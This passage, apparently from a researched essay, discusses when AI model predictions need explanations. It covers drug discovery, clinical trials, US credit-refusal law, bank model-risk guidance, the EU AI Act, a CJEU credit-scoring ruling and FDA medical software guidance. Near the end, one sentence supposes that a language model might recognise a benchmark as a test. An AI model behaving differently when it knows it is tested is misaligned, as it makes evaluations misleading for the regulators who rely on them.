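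Nobody has to trust the software's reasons for proposing rentosertib. Chemists can make the molecule and measure whether it blocks TNIK, other researchers can test it for harm in animals, and trials can compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. A drug proposed by a chemist would have to pass the same tests. The FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery, and London's examples show that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Rentosertib differs from those drugs because scientists can study what blocking TNIK does to lung tissue without understanding the model that suggested the molecule.

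The early clinical results are promising but limited. In 2025, Nature Medicine published a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. The 95% intervals overlapped, so the Phase 3 trial is needed to establish whether the drug works, and would be needed even with an explanation of how the software found TNIK.

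Opacity can still lead to wasted work and avoidable harm. A model might recommend a target mainly because scientists have published a lot about it, much as the cancer predictors recognised famous genes. A company that doesn't notice this could spend years on a drug with little chance of working, and trial participants would bear its side effects for nothing. Opacity can also make it harder for chemists to alter a molecule to remove a side effect, because they may not know why the software included each part. They can find out by making and testing variants, but this takes time.

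It is also hard to learn what an opaque model wrongly rejected. Suppose it ranks 10,000 compounds and the laboratory tests only the best 100. The laboratory could check the rest by testing another 100 at random. If none worked, up to 3% of the rejected compounds, or nearly 300, could still be good. A compound that nobody develops can't harm patients, but they may miss a treatment they need.

### What stands between an error and a patient

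| Use | Possible result of a model error | What could still protect patients |
|---|---|---|
| Impurities | A mutagen stays in the drug | The other model and an expert reviewer |
| AIM-NASH | A trial misjudges who has improved | A pathologist for large errors, and the placebo comparison for errors common to both groups |
| PROCOVA | The trial gives a less precise estimate | Randomization and a model fixed in advance |
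| Rentosertib | A useless or harmful molecule becomes a candidate | Laboratory and animal tests, then clinical trials |

The reasons for a prediction matter most for impurities, because a negative prediction can end the investigation. They matter least for PROCOVA, even though its predictions may come from a deep-learning model that nobody can interpret. In the FDA draft's terms, a mistake about an impurity can have serious consequences, and the models have a lot of influence because there may be no other evidence.

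These safeguards depend on how the model is used, so they don't carry over to other uses. If a clinic used the deep-learning model from the Alzheimer's example to decide which patients to treat, randomization would no longer cancel out its errors, and each wrong prediction could affect someone's care. With a correlation of 0.43, the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in patients' decline. They are accurate enough to make a trial smaller but are a poor basis for deciding whether to treat a particular patient.

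## Where the law asks for reasons whatever the accuracy

In a trial that uses PROCOVA, nobody has to interpret the predictions, because randomization protects the result from their errors. A person refused credit because of a score has no such protection, so laws on credit and automated decisions entitle her to reasons, however accurate the score is. Bank supervisors instead want explanations as evidence that a model works, and US law on medical software accepts them as a partial substitute for such evidence.

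### Reasons for refusing a loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These must be the main reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

When Congress added this duty in 1976, a Senate report argued that reasons would discourage discrimination, teach applicants where their credit fell short and let them correct mistakes. Accuracy is a poor substitute for reasons, especially for correcting mistakes. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly includes someone else's unpaid debt. A more accurate model would get the same file and might count the debt more heavily, because unpaid debts do predict default. The lender won't discover the mistake later, because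 it never learns whether applicants it refused would have repaid. The applicant knows the debt isn't hers, but she can object only if someone tells her it counted against her.

A lender can easily derive reasons from a points-based scorecard. Regulation B's official commentary accepts several methods and describes two. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The following example shows an invented applicant who needed 180 points to pass.

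| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 65 | 5 | 88 | 28 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 33 | 13 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 37 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Total | 145 | 182 | 37 | 210 | 65 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are card balances and length of history under the first method, and late payments and card balances under the second. Both notices would be lawful. The first notice is probably more useful to her, because it compares her with people who were barely approved. Except for reversed signs, the second method gives the same numbers as the version of SHAP that draws unknown inputs from all applicants and ignores correlation.

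A black box has no points to subtract, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, and a bad estimate means a false notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) decided in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this difficulty does not excuse a lender. As Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises the circular, lenders that use complex algorithms in any part of a credit decision still owe the applicant specific reasons. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to pick the nearest item on its sample form if that wasn't the real reason. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably need to tell her more than "purchasing history".

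Both circulars are among the 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* and the list in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the official notice as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The CFPB withdrew only its interpretation, so the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone is therefore still breaking the law. The National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how consumers' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

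### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors mainly need to know whether a model's errors could endanger the bank. From 2011 the main US text on this was SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk. Model risk here means any harm from wrong or misused model outputs, which is broader than its meaning in the FDA's draft. SR 11-7 asked banks to assign informed people who had not built the model to challenge it, check that its design made sense and compare its predictions with outcomes. Interpretability helps most with checking the design, which is how the researchers found the asthma pattern.

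On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that supervisors will criticise a bank only where poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law, not merely for departing from the guidance. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

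Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies rescinded their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. This doesn't affect applicants' right to reasons, which comes from a separate law. A bank might now depart from the model-risk guidance without consequences and still break the law by sending one applicant a false reason.

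The Financial Stability Institute, which advises bank supervisors worldwide, has considered how much explanation supervisors should demand. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues observe that many existing rules on model risk don't mention explainability but assume it, because a bank can't easily document, validate or independently review a model that nobody understands. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the limits the paper finds in current explanation methods, including inaccuracy, instability and the lack of a known right answer to check an explanation against.

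Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. They would let banks use complex models that perform better but are hard to explain, provided the banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest limiting the model to certain kinds of exposure or setting an output floor. If the standard formula requires $100 million of capital and the bank's model only $60 million, a floor of 72.5% means the bank must hold $72.5 million, however confident it is in the model.

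The floor limits the damage from undetected errors, much like the blood test that the FDA lets a drug company use to compensate for an opaque model. It is a sensible way to protect a bank, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who needs to know why the model scored her as it did.

### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate articles for the reliability of a model, the needs of its users and the rights of the people it affects. All three apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

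| Article | Requirement | Purpose | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Users can interpret the output, and instructions state the system's accuracy and limits | Help for the lender's staff | December 2, 2027 |
| 15 | The system has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares | Reliability | December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can get an explanation | Reasons for the applicant | August 2, 2026, but with doubts |

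The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to describe its performance for particular groups, when appropriate, and foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and the article doesn't require an interpretable model. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum accuracy.

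The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, with no exception for accurate systems. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it leaves out most medical software, including scores like eCART.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start dates for Articles 13 and 15 when it postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For products under Annex I, both articles start on August 2, 2028. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear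 whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

The exemption for older systems could matter more. Under the amended Act, a system already in use when the high-risk rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts it from Article 86 too. A private lender could introduce a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design alone and never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

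### A refused phone contract

The lender would still have duties under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled on what the scored person must be told.

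A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and a second court then asked the Court of Justice what explanation would be enough.

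An expert appointed by the second court had proposed that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data assigned the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her assessment. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

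A lender can't comply just by handing over its model's equation, even if the model is interpretable. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Any lender can find this out by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, so even a lender with a black box may be able to comply.

Huang and Grote's work suggests that a counterfactual explanation of this kind might not reveal that a file contains someone else's debt. The ruling partly solves this problem by requiring that people also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. If a company thinks the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't deny people the right to an explanation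 in every case that involves trade secrets.

The court said the main purpose of the right is to let people state their view and contest the decision. Evidence that the scoring was accurate on average would not have helped CK do either. She could tell something was wrong only because the score she received contradicted the refusal.

### Medical software that shows its reasons

In the US, a company can submit less evidence before selling medical software if the software explains its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so it does not need FDA review. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on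 them (Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*).

A neural network that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion no matter how good its explanations are. Software could meet all four criteria if it uses a patient's record to recommend an antibiotic and displays the test results and treatment guideline behind the recommendation.

The latest version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, replaced one issued on January 6. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm (Frier Levitt). Clinicians therefore still get some information about performance, but the FDA doesn't check it before the software goes on sale.

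The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version in one respect. The FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria (Hooper Lundy). But the FDA says that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician may have no time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "time-critical" and says the guidance does not discuss AI.

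The exemption makes sense only if clinicians who can review a recommendation catch enough of its errors. Suppose an exempt tool is wrong for 8% of patients, while an FDA-reviewed black box is wrong for 3%, and nobody catches the black box's errors. The exempt tool is safer only if clinicians catch more than five-eighths of its mistakes. Expecting that seems optimistic, given that in the randomized experiment explanations did not clearly protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

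For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA is considering an approach that relies much more on performance, which it described in a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026. The proposed "competency assessment" borrows from the training of physicians, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026). A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, and the developer would then confirm its performance in clinical use. After approval, monitoring might have to cover both the device maker's model and the foundation model it is built on, which another company may change. The amount of evidence required would depend on the clinical significance of the device's task and how autonomously the device acts. These two factors resemble decision consequence and model influence in the FDA's draft for drugs.

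This is close to how people judge doctors, who qualify through exams and supervised practice without anyone tracing their thoughts. But medical exams can leave a lot untested because examiners assume that a candidate who can diagnose pneumonia will also notice when a chart belongs to a different patient. A language model might pass the same exam and fail to notice the wrong chart. It might also recognise the benchmark as a test. The proposal is at an early stage. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and counts 26 questions in it. The comment period closed on October 19.

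### True reasons that explain little

Critics of these rights can object that a company may give true reasons that are almost useless. Regulation B's commentary gives the example of a lender refusing a loan because of the "age of automobile". The lender must disclose this factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, but need not explain how or why it counted against her. She can't tell whether her car was too old or too new, or why its age should matter.

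Counterfactuals can also be selective. Suppose a woman would have got a loan if she had either earned €200 more a month or lived in a different district. A lender that mentions only her income gives her a target but hides the reason she would be most likely to challenge as discriminatory. Article 86 may not prevent this, because the lender initially decides which elements of its decision were the "main" ones. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86's practical impact may be limited, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right.

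Even a brief reason can help someone contest an error. If a lender cites an unpaid debt and the applicant has never had one, she knows her file is wrong and doesn't need to understand the model to prove it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a business manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Vredenburgh's moral case for a right to reasons also depends partly on people being able to challenge mistakes.

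The reply is convincing for errors in a person's data, provided the reason is specific enough. An applicant who is told about a debt can show that it isn't hers, but if the reason given is only "credit history", she won't know to look for one. The reply is much weaker when the data are correct and the model is wrong. She can't show that the model gives debts too much weight, because she would need the records of thousands of other borrowers.
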